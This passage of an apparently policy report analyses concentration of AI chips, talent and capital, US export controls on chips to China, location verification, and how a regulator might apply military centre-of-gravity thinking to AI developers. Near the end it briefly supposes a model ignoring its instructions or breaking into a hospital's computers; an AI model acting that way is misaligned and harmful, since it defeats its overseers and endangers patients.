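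Google owns by far the most AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates its holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Almost 4 million of these come from TPUs, the processors Google designs itself. A 25% share adds 625 points to an HHI of ownership, nearly twice what all five developers together add to the HHI of use.

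The other four hyperscalers' shares are less certain, so the index can only be estimated as a range. If the four split their combined 46% equally, they and Google would together add about 1,154 to the index. Meta owns roughly a tenth of the world total, and no one owns more than Google, so even a very uneven split would raise that figure only to about 1,470. Among the remaining owners, CoreWeave is probably the largest, with around 4%, and all Chinese companies together have about 5%, excluding smuggled chips. The full index is therefore between 1,150 and 1,600, below the threshold for a highly concentrated market.

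Five companies can own 71% of the world's AI chips without the market being highly concentrated under the HHI, which gives heavy weight to one or two dominant firms because those are what merger agencies worry about. A regulator who wants to reach most of the chips cares more about how many companies it needs to contact, so the concentration ratio is a better guide. The five-company ratio is 71% for owners of the chips and 38% for users of those in operation.

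Measured concentration also depends on which chips are counted. Epoch AI estimates that the hyperscalers own about 60% of the AI compute from Nvidia chips. Their share of all AI compute is higher because Google and Amazon also own large numbers of processors they designed themselves. A rule that applied only to Nvidia chips would miss most of Google's compute.

The firm using a data centre can change even when the owner does not. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, for up to $15 billion a year, a price that also covers part of a second site. If that capacity had moved in December 2025 and nothing else had changed, the five-firm index of use would have risen from 2,219 to about 2,359, while the ownership index would have stayed the same. A regulator therefore needs up-to-date rental contracts to measure use, but can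 rely more on sales records to measure ownership.

Epoch attributes chips to owners informally, without strict legal or financial tests. For example, it lists Colossus 2 under SpaceXAI, although outside investors share ownership. An official drafting a binding rule would have to find out who legally controls each data centre and who can disconnect a customer.

### The suppliers behind the data centres

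AI chip design is much more concentrated than AI chip ownership. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold more than 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold, or at least 65%. That share adds 4,225 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of market shares. Google's TPUs account for almost 20% and add nearly 400 points, so the two designers bring the index to about 4,600 before counting Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

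Google built its TPUs mainly for its own data centres, where it also rents them to others. A cloud company that wanted AI chips in 2025 couldn't simply order TPUs instead of Nvidia's. Leaving TPUs out of the market raises Nvidia's share to about 81% and its contribution to roughly 6,600. TPUs may become easier to buy, because Broadcom, which helps Google produce them, plans to sell them to outside customers such as Anthropic.

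Since TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, it has at least 65% of AI chip fabrication, and orders from other designers push its share higher. ASML has a monopoly on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, so that market has the maximum concentration score of 10,000. Advanced AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory to supply data fast enough to keep them working. Nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. A market supplied entirely by three firms scores at least 3,333, whatever their shares.

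Concentration therefore falls along the supply chain from lithography machines to data centre customers. A regulator working upstream deals with fewer companies, but those companies know less about how their products are used. ASML can't tell which models developers will train on chips made with its machines, whereas Oracle knows who is renting its chips in Abilene, and OpenAI knows what it is training on them.

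Adding up H100-equivalents also hides some differences between chips. The unit is based on each chip's specified maximum speed for 8-bit calculations, but chips with the same rating may differ in memory and software reliability. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, which is usually limited by calculation speed. Inference depends more on moving data in and out of memory, so a company's real share of inference capacity could be noticeably different.

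### Talent

Research talent has no standard unit like the H100-equivalent for compute, but companies' hiring provides some evidence of how concentrated it is. Zeki Data, a British firm, used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten AI companies. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of the hires for these jobs across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), but by 2025–26 its share was only 18.6%.

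DeepMind's earlier share of regional hiring contributes 2,401 points to the HHI, which puts the market above 1,800 however the other companies divided the rest. Its later share contributes only 346. DeepMind's share fell by thirty percentage points in about three years, while the hyperscalers' combined share of chip ownership changed by eight points in almost two. A regulator who designed a rule around DeepMind's dominance in 2023 would have needed a new one by 2026.

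Zeki also measured how many people each company hired for every one who left. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. The 2025 ratios were 3 for Meta, 5.7 for OpenAI and 22 for Anthropic. These ratios show which way people are moving but not each company's share of the talent, because a company that hires 22 people and loses 1 has the same ratio as one that hires 2,200 and loses 100. Anthropic's ratio may also reflect how recently it hired most of its staff, since people who have just started a job are less likely to leave.

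The destinations of people leaving DeepMind give a better idea of their alternatives. Over twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. These three competitors took 60% in total, and the other 40% went elsewhere, including to new companies. This supports the Medium rating that Sastry and colleagues gave talent for concentration.

Headcounts treat everyone as equal, but only a relatively small group of people know how to train and improve a frontier model. A company might have many researchers but few of these people. Zeki's count leaves out managers and executives, some of whom have this knowledge, and it probably misses people who have little public information about them. The choice of ten companies creates the same problem as Epoch's choice of five. Adding universities and start-ups would make each company's share smaller.

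Citations would give more weight to influential researchers, but they depend on companies letting their staff publish. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced stricter reviews and a six-month delay for some sensitive papers, which could reduce its citations even if every author stayed. Citations could also remain high after authors leave. Of the 29 people who wrote the paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, 13 no longer work there. Crediting the paper's citations to DeepMind shows where the work was done, but not necessarily where the researchers are now.

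### Capital

Money is easy to count but hard to convert into a useful market share. Epoch AI (2025) found that the frontier AI companies in its data had together raised about $100 billion in equity and debt by September 2025. This total doesn't show what share of all AI funding they received, and it goes out of date quickly. OpenAI alone plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, half that total.

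Measuring each company's share of funding would also miss much of the money spent on AI. OpenAI and Anthropic raise money from investors, but Google and Meta can pay for AI with profits from their other businesses. According to Epoch, spending on AI chips and data centres now takes up most of the hyperscalers' operating profits. Little of that spending appears in statistics on investment rounds. A ranking by funds raised could make Google look like a small AI developer, even though it owns a quarter of the world's AI compute.

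Spending is a better measure, though it doesn't always match the amount of compute a company has. In 2025 OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing and Anthropic $6.8 billion, so OpenAI accounted for 71% of the two companies' combined spending. At the end of the year, it had about 59% of their combined compute. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or it may pay less for compute because it uses many of Amazon's and Google's cheaper chips. If a regulator set a spending threshold, a developer that negotiated good prices could stay below it while having more compute than a competitor above it.

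If regulators act through capital, the concentration of investors matters more than that of developers. Nvidia's $30 billion stake in OpenAI equals nearly a third of what all the frontier companies in Epoch's data had raised by September 2025, so a measure that counted every investor equally would understate how concentrated the funding is.

### Public trust

More or fewer people may trust a company, but public trust has no comparable market share. If OpenAI rents a chip, Anthropic can't use it at the same time, but a person can trust both companies or neither, so one company can gain trust without leaving less for the other.

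An HHI for public trust is misleading because it measures how trust is divided between developers, not how much trust there is. Suppose 60% of people trust one developer and 40% trust another. Treating those figures as market shares gives an HHI of 5,200. If a serious accident then halves both figures, to 30% and 20%, the developers' shares of the combined trust are still 60% and 40%, so the HHI is still 5,200.

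A developer's number of customers doesn't measure how much the public trusts it. OpenAI has around a billion users, but some use ChatGPT because their employer pays for it, and others may use it while distrusting the company. A regulator who wants to act through public trust should measure how much people trust each developer and whether that trust changes what customers, neighbours and politicians do.

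### When concentration gives a regulator little power

A high HHI doesn't guarantee that an input is scarce or within a regulator's reach. The market for designing AI chips, which Nvidia dominates, has an HHI of at least 4,600, but an American threat to withhold Nvidia's products wouldn't work on every developer. Google trains Gemini on its own TPUs. Anthropic rents Nvidia chips, and losing them would hurt it but not stop it, because it also rents TPUs and Amazon's Trainium processors. Epoch thinks that one generation of Trainium made up about half of Anthropic's fleet by power at the end of 2025.

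In that case the official could still turn to Google and Amazon, since both are American. China is a harder case because the substitute comes from a supplier outside American authority. After the US tightened its controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers, Nvidia paused its official exports. Huawei then overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, measured by the chips' rated speeds, which may overstate their real performance.

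The controls may well have left Chinese developers with less compute than they would otherwise have had. But if American officials offered those developers chips in return for accepting safety inspections, Nvidia's share of worldwide sales would be a poor guide to the offer's value, because the developers could compare it with what they were already buying at home. China's own market may also be highly concentrated, but its largest supplier is now a Chinese company that Washington can't order to withhold chips.

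## Denying chips to a rival state

The United States restricts chip exports to China so that Chinese developers have less compute, whereas most regulators want the companies they regulate to keep working, but more carefully. The controls can therefore succeed without anyone in China agreeing to change their behaviour. They can fail if Chinese companies get American chips through intermediaries, or if China learns to make good enough chips itself.

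### Watching a network and cutting it off

In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) explain where this kind of power comes from. They treat the world economy as a network of nodes, such as banks and internet exchanges, joined by ties. They argue that such networks concentrate power, whereas earlier theorists expected them to spread it because everyone in them depends on everyone else. Newcomers prefer to connect to nodes that already have many connections, a service becomes more useful as more people join it, and the operators of busy nodes learn more than those of quiet ones. As a result, most traffic passes through a few hubs, mainly in the United States and other rich countries. Companies built these hubs to save money, but governments can use them for other purposes.

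A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few people could observe everyone else. The state can also limit or penalise other countries' use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Britain had both advantages when London was the centre of trade, finance and insurance. Its military planners could see where strategic goods were going and how to interrupt them.

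To exploit a hub on its territory, a state also needs domestic institutions that can give orders to whoever runs it. Farrell and Newman compare two cases. In financial messaging, the US and its allies could both collect information and cut countries off, as long as they agreed. On the internet, the US could make companies hand over information without anyone's consent, but it had no institutions that could order them to disconnect another country.

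Farrell and Newman's theory fits AI chips fairly well. It excludes commodities that many suppliers sell, but a handful of companies dominate the AI chip supply chain. The US also has the institutions to restrict exports, because the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require export licences and refuse to grant them. Its authority abroad rests largely on the foreign direct product rule. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that this rule can cover an item made entirely outside the US, with no American parts, if its maker used American design software or a machine designed in the US. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan can therefore need an American licence. Enforcement is weaker than the law. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* describes BIS as chronically underfunded and unable to inspect every chip.

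### Performance limits and redesigned chips

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, and limited the help Americans could give to related work anywhere in the world, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). For chips, BIS set numerical thresholds instead of listing products. A chip needed a licence if it reached the thresholds for both processing performance and the speed at which it could exchange data with other chips.

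The measure of performance, now called total processing performance or TPP, multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000. The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it reached both a TPP of 4,800 and a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for the links between chips. Nvidia could therefore keep the full processing speed and slow down the links, as it did when it turned the A100 into the A800 and the H100 into the H800.

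A year later BIS closed the gap with two changes, described in Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023). It dropped the link-speed test, so high performance alone was enough to require a licence, and it added a limit on performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area. Without the density limit, a customer could replace one restricted chip with four smaller ones, each with a quarter of the area and performance. The limit covers the smaller chips because they have the same performance density as the large one.

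Nvidia's next design for China, the H20, met both new limits. It was physically large but had much less processing power than the H100. It kept fast memory, which made it more useful for inference than for training. The table gives rounded values from Nvidia's specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Restricted by the 2022 limits | Restricted by the 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
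| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 5,000 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,400 | 900 | No | No |

The redesigns show a general problem with numerical limits. A published limit lets honest exporters know what they may sell, but it also lets chip designers build products that fall just below it. In 2023, BIS tried to reduce this problem by creating a "grey zone" of slightly weaker chips and requiring sellers to notify it before exporting them. Officials could then object to a particular sale without lowering the limit for everyone.

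Exports that reach a limit are still legal with a licence, and whether BIS grants one depends on its review policy. In 2023 the policy was to deny applications for China by default, but to approve them by default for some other countries where BIS worried more about resale. BIS also applied the rule to companies based in China wherever they operated, so that a Chinese firm couldn't avoid it by ordering chips through a foreign subsidiary.

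Export controls on chips reduce China's compute the same year. Controls on equipment such as lithography machines work more slowly, but they reduce the number of chips that Chinese factories can make for years. In 2023 BIS extended its controls to more equipment for making advanced chips, apparently to match Dutch and Japanese restrictions (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, 2023). In December 2024 it restricted high-bandwidth memory and extended its authority to certain foreign-made machines containing any American chip. Since BIS presumes that all chipmaking machines contain one, it could claim authority over almost every such machine in the world, although the restrictions applied only to certain buyers and destinations.

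Equipment controls don't stop a foreign factory from unknowingly making chips for a restricted customer. Chips that TSMC made for the Chinese company Sophgo turned out to be parts of Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, puts the number of these chips in the millions, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. The Bureau of Industry and Security responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. Under this rule, a chip factory must presume that any sufficiently advanced chip it makes is a restricted AI processor, unless an exemption applies.

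### From the diffusion rule to remote access

The AI diffusion rule, also from January 2025, was the Biden administration's most ambitious control. It required licences worldwide, treated countries differently by tier, and restricted exports of some model weights as well as chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS rescinded it in November 2026. According to Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements* (2026), nobody enforced the rule while it was in place.

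Policy towards China changed several times. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell even its H20 chip there, which stopped sales. In July the administration said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from these sales. Chinese officials then questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it.

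In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, which has the processing speed of an H100 and more memory, to approved Chinese customers. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that a BIS rule of January 2026 replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to about the H200's level. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, and an independent laboratory in the US had to test the chips. The US also charged a 25% tariff on the chips when they entered the country.

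Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, reported the first deliveries in August. By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government. It withheld approval for large-scale imports, and in November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October, then announced on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. The Business Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the US never approved sales to China of Blackwell, the newer generation that OpenAI used to train Astra.

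None of these rules dealt properly with renting chips. A Chinese developer that couldn't import Nvidia chips could send its training job to a data centre in Malaysia that had bought them legally. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls this the remote access gap. A rule in effect since 19 November 2026 requires a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. That threshold is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and less than 1% of the chips in the Astra run.

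BIS wrote the details of the rule to prevent obvious evasions. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting a cluster between two sites. An exporter must get information about the data centre's customers and who controls them, and if the operator refuses to provide it, BIS will presume that the exporter knew about a restricted use. The rule exempts computing used only to recommend products or content. It also requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion.

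The rule can cover chips that left the US years ago. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre needs permission if it begins to use them for a large Chinese customer. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence or risk losing access to future American chips. This gives the US some control over foreign data centres, but only while their operators want more American hardware. The customer checks also help the US see who is using the chips, which Farrell and Newman call a panopticon, in addition to its existing power to cut off supply, which they call a chokepoint.

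### How much compute China has

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI compute at the end of 2025, or roughly a million H100-equivalents. That is less than any one of the top American hyperscalers owned. Epoch divides its estimates of total chip sales among owners using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' reports and its own research on large data centres. For China, it counts the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that customers in the mainland bought.

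China's share has fallen over time, which is consistent with the controls working but does not prove it. A share can fall while the number of chips grows, and American companies spent so much on data centres in these years that China's share might have shrunk without the controls. Epoch also leaves out smuggled chips and foreign cloud capacity rented by Chinese companies, the two categories that controls are most likely to increase.

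Smuggling is hard to measure because the people who know the quantities have reason to hide them. Kellerman reports an estimate of 140,000 advanced chips in 2024. Epoch cites Grunewald and Fist for "over 100,000", with a lot of uncertainty. Both figures probably come from the same research, so they don't independently confirm each other. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Grunewald describes the usual method. A shell company or distributor legally imports the chips into a third country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Some shipments contain a handful of chips and others about 10,000. Transformer also cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months.

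If smugglers brought 140,000 H100s into China in both 2024 and 2025, its share of the world's compute would rise from just over 5% to between 6% and 7%. Epoch likewise thinks smuggling is unlikely to reach the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap. But the estimate that Kellerman reports implies that smuggled chips provided about 10% of China's own training capacity, or 40% at the high end of the range. A single shipment of 10,000 chips could be very important to the developer that received it.

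In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Prosecutions like this one show that the trade exists, but they can't be used to estimate what fraction of it investigators catch.

Offshore rental may be larger than smuggling. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by Jefferies, an investment bank, that the November 2026 rules could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. At the Abilene campus's cost per chip, including the buildings, even the lower figure would pay for 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. The forecast is only a rough indication of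 the scale of offshore rental, because Jefferies was forecasting lost sales, not measuring rentals, and the rules also affect customers with no Chinese clients.

Huawei is the main domestic alternative. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman who opposes further controls, says that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The figure counts chips regardless of their power. Even if each matched an H100, which is probably generous, Huawei's total would provide less than a tenth of the computing power that the world's chipmakers sold in an average half of 2025. Some of Huawei's earlier output also depended on chips from TSMC, so its growth may exaggerate what Chinese factories can make by themselves.

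The H200s in Hong Kong have about the same rated speed as H100s, so 600,000 of them would have increased China's stock at the end of 2025 by more than half. Washington's decision to allow exports could have added more to China's compute than a year of smuggling, but Beijing cancelled most of the effect by refusing the chips.

### From chips to models

China has a twentieth of the world's AI compute, yet in January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of only seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. A few months earlier, it had estimated that open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by about three months on average. Both estimates used an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, so they could understate the gap if developers train their models specifically to do well on benchmarks.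 Many leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the two estimates partly cover the same models. Both are too old to cover most models released in 2026.

The lag is short partly because a country doesn't need a large share of the world's chips to train one good model. The chips for the Astra run were equivalent to around 250,000 H100s, or a quarter of the total Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. A single Chinese developer would struggle to get that many because its competitors want them too, but the country as a whole could manage a run of that size. Conducting several runs at once, testing many ideas beforehand and then serving a billion users would be much harder. The controls may therefore have a larger effect on how many experiments a developer can run and how many customers it can serve than on the score of its best model.

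Followers can also save compute by learning from leaders. Algorithms spread through published papers, and a developer can train a model on another model's answers. The diffusion rule would have restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, but BIS removed the whole rule. Chip controls don't stop a Chinese company from downloading an open-weight model.

DeepSeek shows how hard it is to tell what the controls achieved. The company said it trained V3, the model behind its breakthrough in early 2025, on 2,048 H800s. If that is accurate, it used chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 limits and that were restricted only in 2023. Moolenaar's committee concluded that DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips, but restricted chips in a Chinese data centre weren't necessarily smuggled. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the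 ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. The company's success is good evidence that the controls didn't prevent a strong model, and Liang's complaint is some evidence that they made it harder to build.

Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have been without the controls. A seven-month lag might otherwise have been two months, or still seven. Anyone judging the policy should keep chip stocks separate from model capability, because there is strong evidence that China has far less compute but only weak evidence that this has slowed its models by any particular amount. How much the compute gap will matter in future depends partly on whether training compute continues to predict capability.

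### Verifying where a chip is

A licence lets BIS decide where a chip should go, but gives it little information about where the chip ends up. Location verification would help with this. In the version Grunewald describes, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. The server measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so if *t* is the time for the round trip and *c* is the speed of light, the chip's distance *d* from the server must satisfy:

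d ≤ ct / 2

If a server in Kuala Lumpur sends a message to a chip and receives the reply 2 milliseconds later, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away, because light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways. The chip can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. Slow networks can make a chip appear farther away than it is, but not nearer. Developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100s.

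Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that smugglers could send location signals through proxies or disable them, and that tracking would burden honest companies more than criminals. The proxy objection is weaker against a system that estimates location from how long a chip takes to respond. A proxy in Malaysia would still have to wait for the real chip in China to produce its proof of identity, unless somebody had extracted the chip's secret key. Disabling the signal is easier, but a chip may also stop responding because it is broken or in storage, so BIS would have to treat silence as a reason to investigate, not as proof of smuggling.

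Hoefer's best objection is that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A chip in Singapore could be running an American company's cloud service or training a model for a client with ties to China. Location verification could help against smuggling, but it wouldn't stop restricted users from accessing chips remotely, which is why the November 2026 rule relies on customer checks.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location verification, thinks it would allow BIS to approve more exports. Without it, the group argues, BIS must either restrict sales so broadly that customers turn to Chinese chips, or approve sales and accept more smuggling. This argument is reasonable for countries such as Malaysia, where the US is happy for most customers to buy chips, but it doesn't apply to sales the US wants to prevent anyway.

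The Chip Security Act would make location verification compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster led a bipartisan House version. The House Rules Committee's August text (2025) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a location-verification mechanism on covered chips before export. The committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), written a month earlier, would accept periodic inspections of the data centre or, in some circumstances, certification by an American company that controls the chips, as alternatives to signals sent to a landmark server. Exporters would have to report credible information about diversion.

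The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Its supporters then sought to attach it and two other bills to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would increase congressional oversight of chip exports, and the Match Act would press American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose agreement they needed, approved adding all three to the final package. Both houses still have to vote on the package, but Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that his approval makes the three bills much more likely to become law, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a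 century.

### Preserving a lead or speeding up substitution

Supporters of the controls argue that even a temporary lead in compute is worth having, because it lets American developers run more experiments and serve more customers, and leaves China's armed forces with less capable systems than they might otherwise have. The restrictions also cover memory and chipmaking equipment, so China can't replace Nvidia just by designing a good processor. It also needs factories that can make the processor in large numbers, and those factories need machines that very few companies sell.

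Opponents reply that cutting off a customer creates a competitor. The Townhall piece cites a 1998 law that put American satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after reports that American companies might have helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by building a supply chain without the US and advertising satellites with no American parts, and the US industry lost business. The piece predicts that restricting AI chips would likewise send customers to Huawei, leave Nvidia with less revenue for research, and make companies that build on Huawei's hardware and software hard to win back. That last point uses Farrell and Newman's own reasoning about hubs, since a Chinese hub would also benefit from every new user.

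Building an independent supply chain will probably be harder for AI chips than for satellites, because China would need a substitute for ASML's most advanced lithography machines, and ASML still has a monopoly on them. The claim about lost revenue is doubtful while chips are scarce. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the November 2026 rules would not affect its total revenue, because other customers were waiting for the same chips. She might have been trying to reassure investors, but a company with a long backlog can sell to other customers.

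Supporters and opponents of the export controls can both cite the H200s in Hong Kong as evidence. Supporters can argue that China was going to pursue self-reliance anyway, since it rejected good American chips when it could buy them. Opponents can answer that Beijing learned from three years of restrictions not to depend on a supplier that Washington might cut off again. The second explanation is at least as plausible. If it is right, relaxing the controls now won't undo the incentive they created, which weakens both the case for the original policy and the case for abandoning it.

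The controls also reduce goodwill among allies. Farrell and Newman warn about overusing these tools and how targeted states will respond, and describe European anger in 2018, when the US reimposed sanctions on Iran that applied to foreign firms. The Match Act risks a similar reaction. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, so Washington is asking a Dutch company to bear much of the cost of an American policy. If allied suppliers respond by removing American technology from their products, the foreign direct product rule will cover fewer of those products.

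The two arguments partly concern different periods. Farrell and Newman expect established networks to resist change in the short and medium term, but not forever. So far China has much less compute than the US, and Huawei's output is too small to change that quickly. A government has good reason to maintain the controls if it expects the next few years of AI development to be decisive, but if it is preparing for decades of competition, it should worry more about the factories China is building in response.

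## Regulating firms that are not opponents

Export controls treat Chinese developers as opponents. American officials can't treat OpenAI that way, because American companies rely on its models, and its staff are often the first to notice when a model misbehaves. Much of the thinking about chokepoints comes from war and sanctions, where the aim is to weaken an opponent. Some of it still applies to domestic developers, but only after regulators remove the parts that depend on treating the target as an enemy.

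### Centres of gravity

The military search for a decisive target goes back to the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, whose *On War* (1832) described an enemy's centre of gravity as "the hub of all power and movement, on which everything depends". This was often the army, but could also be the capital, an ally's army or, in a popular uprising, the leaders and public opinion. Clausewitz advised commanders to trace the enemy's strength to as few sources as possible, ideally one, and to concentrate their attack there.

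The American services later gave the term conflicting meanings. Military Strategy Magazine's *Clausewitz & Contemporary Conflict* explains that the Army and Navy saw centres of gravity as sources of strength, while the Marine Corps saw them as critical vulnerabilities. Strange (1996), in *Centers of Gravity & Critical Vulnerabilities*, tried to end the confusion by giving each idea its own name:

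- A centre of gravity is a primary source of moral or physical strength, power and resistance.
- A critical capability is the thing it can do that makes it important in a particular situation.
- Critical requirements are the conditions, resources and means that this capability depends on.
- Critical vulnerabilities are requirements, or parts of them, that an attacker can disrupt with decisive results, preferably at little cost and risk.

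Strange's example is the British and Canadian raid on the French port of Dieppe in August 1942. One German centre of gravity was the defenders on the headlands, whose critical capability was to fire along the length of the main beach. They needed advance warning, ammunition, protected positions, wire that held the attackers in the open, and no threat from behind. The last requirement looked vulnerable, so the attackers planned to land battalions on either side and overrun the headlands from the rear.

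John Warden, a US Air Force colonel who helped plan the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, proposed a different model in *The Enemy as a System* (1995). He described an enemy state as five concentric rings, with leadership at the centre, then essentials such as electricity and oil, infrastructure, population and finally the armed forces. He wanted aircraft to strike many targets at once, especially near the centre, so that the enemy couldn't repair the damage fast enough to keep functioning. Strange's chain is more useful for choosing a chokepoint because it requires the planner to say what each target enables the enemy to do.

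### Strange's chain applied to an AI developer

Writers on centres of gravity have mostly analysed armies and states, and the application to OpenAI below is an inference from Strange's definitions.

| Link in the chain | OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Centre of gravity | The organisation of researchers, engineers and managers that builds the models |
| Critical capability | Training and running a model at the frontier |
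| Critical requirements | Compute, electricity, data, money, experienced staff, customers, legal permission |
| Critical vulnerabilities | Rented chips that Oracle can disconnect; new capital from a few large investors |

Strange would not call compute the centre of gravity of AI, because he reserves the term for something that can itself resist, and chips do nothing until someone uses them. He makes a similar point about capital cities. If a government can flee its capital and work effectively elsewhere, the centre of gravity is the officials rather than the city. OpenAI's staff could likewise move to another data centre, if they could find one with enough chips.

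Data is a requirement but hardly a vulnerability for OpenAI, which gets it from many places. Google owns its data centres, so its vulnerable requirement is further up the supply chain, at the factories that make its processors. Public support is harder to classify because, according to Strange, a people's will can be a source of great strength, a weakness, or just strong enough to be a requirement. For most developers it is probably just a requirement, since they need only enough public tolerance to get permits and keep customers.

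### What changes when the firm is not an enemy

In war, damaging the enemy is progress. But if a regulator cut the power at Abilene, OpenAI would lose a training run, its customers would lose a service, and its safety staff would lose the chips they use for testing. Targeting the leadership, as Warden preferred, would be even worse, because a developer with paralysed leaders would still have dangerous models on its servers and nobody able to decide what to do about them.

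The military analysis also assumes that the two sides have incompatible goals, as the German gunners and the Canadian infantry did at Dieppe. OpenAI and a safety regulator disagree about cost, speed and who should decide, but both would be worse off if a model broke into a hospital's computers.

Strange lists good intelligence among the attackers' requirements at Dieppe. A commander has to get such information by spying on the enemy, but a regulator can ask firms for it. Satellite images will not show that a model has started to ignore its instructions, and the people who can see this may say less if they expect the regulator to use the information to choose targets.

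Finally, a campaign ends, but a regulator will soon have to deal with the same firm over its next product. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, appeared eleven weeks after the first version. A regulator that wins one dispute by surprising or humiliating the firm may be in a weaker position in the next.

Even when firms are not opponents, a regulator still needs to map what each developer depends on and who provides it. It also needs deterrence, because some firms will cheat. A developer that hides a training run from inspectors is acting as an opponent in that matter, and the regulator should know beforehand which supplier it would call. It is difficult to keep such threats ready without treating every firm as a suspect.

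### Persuasion first, penalties later

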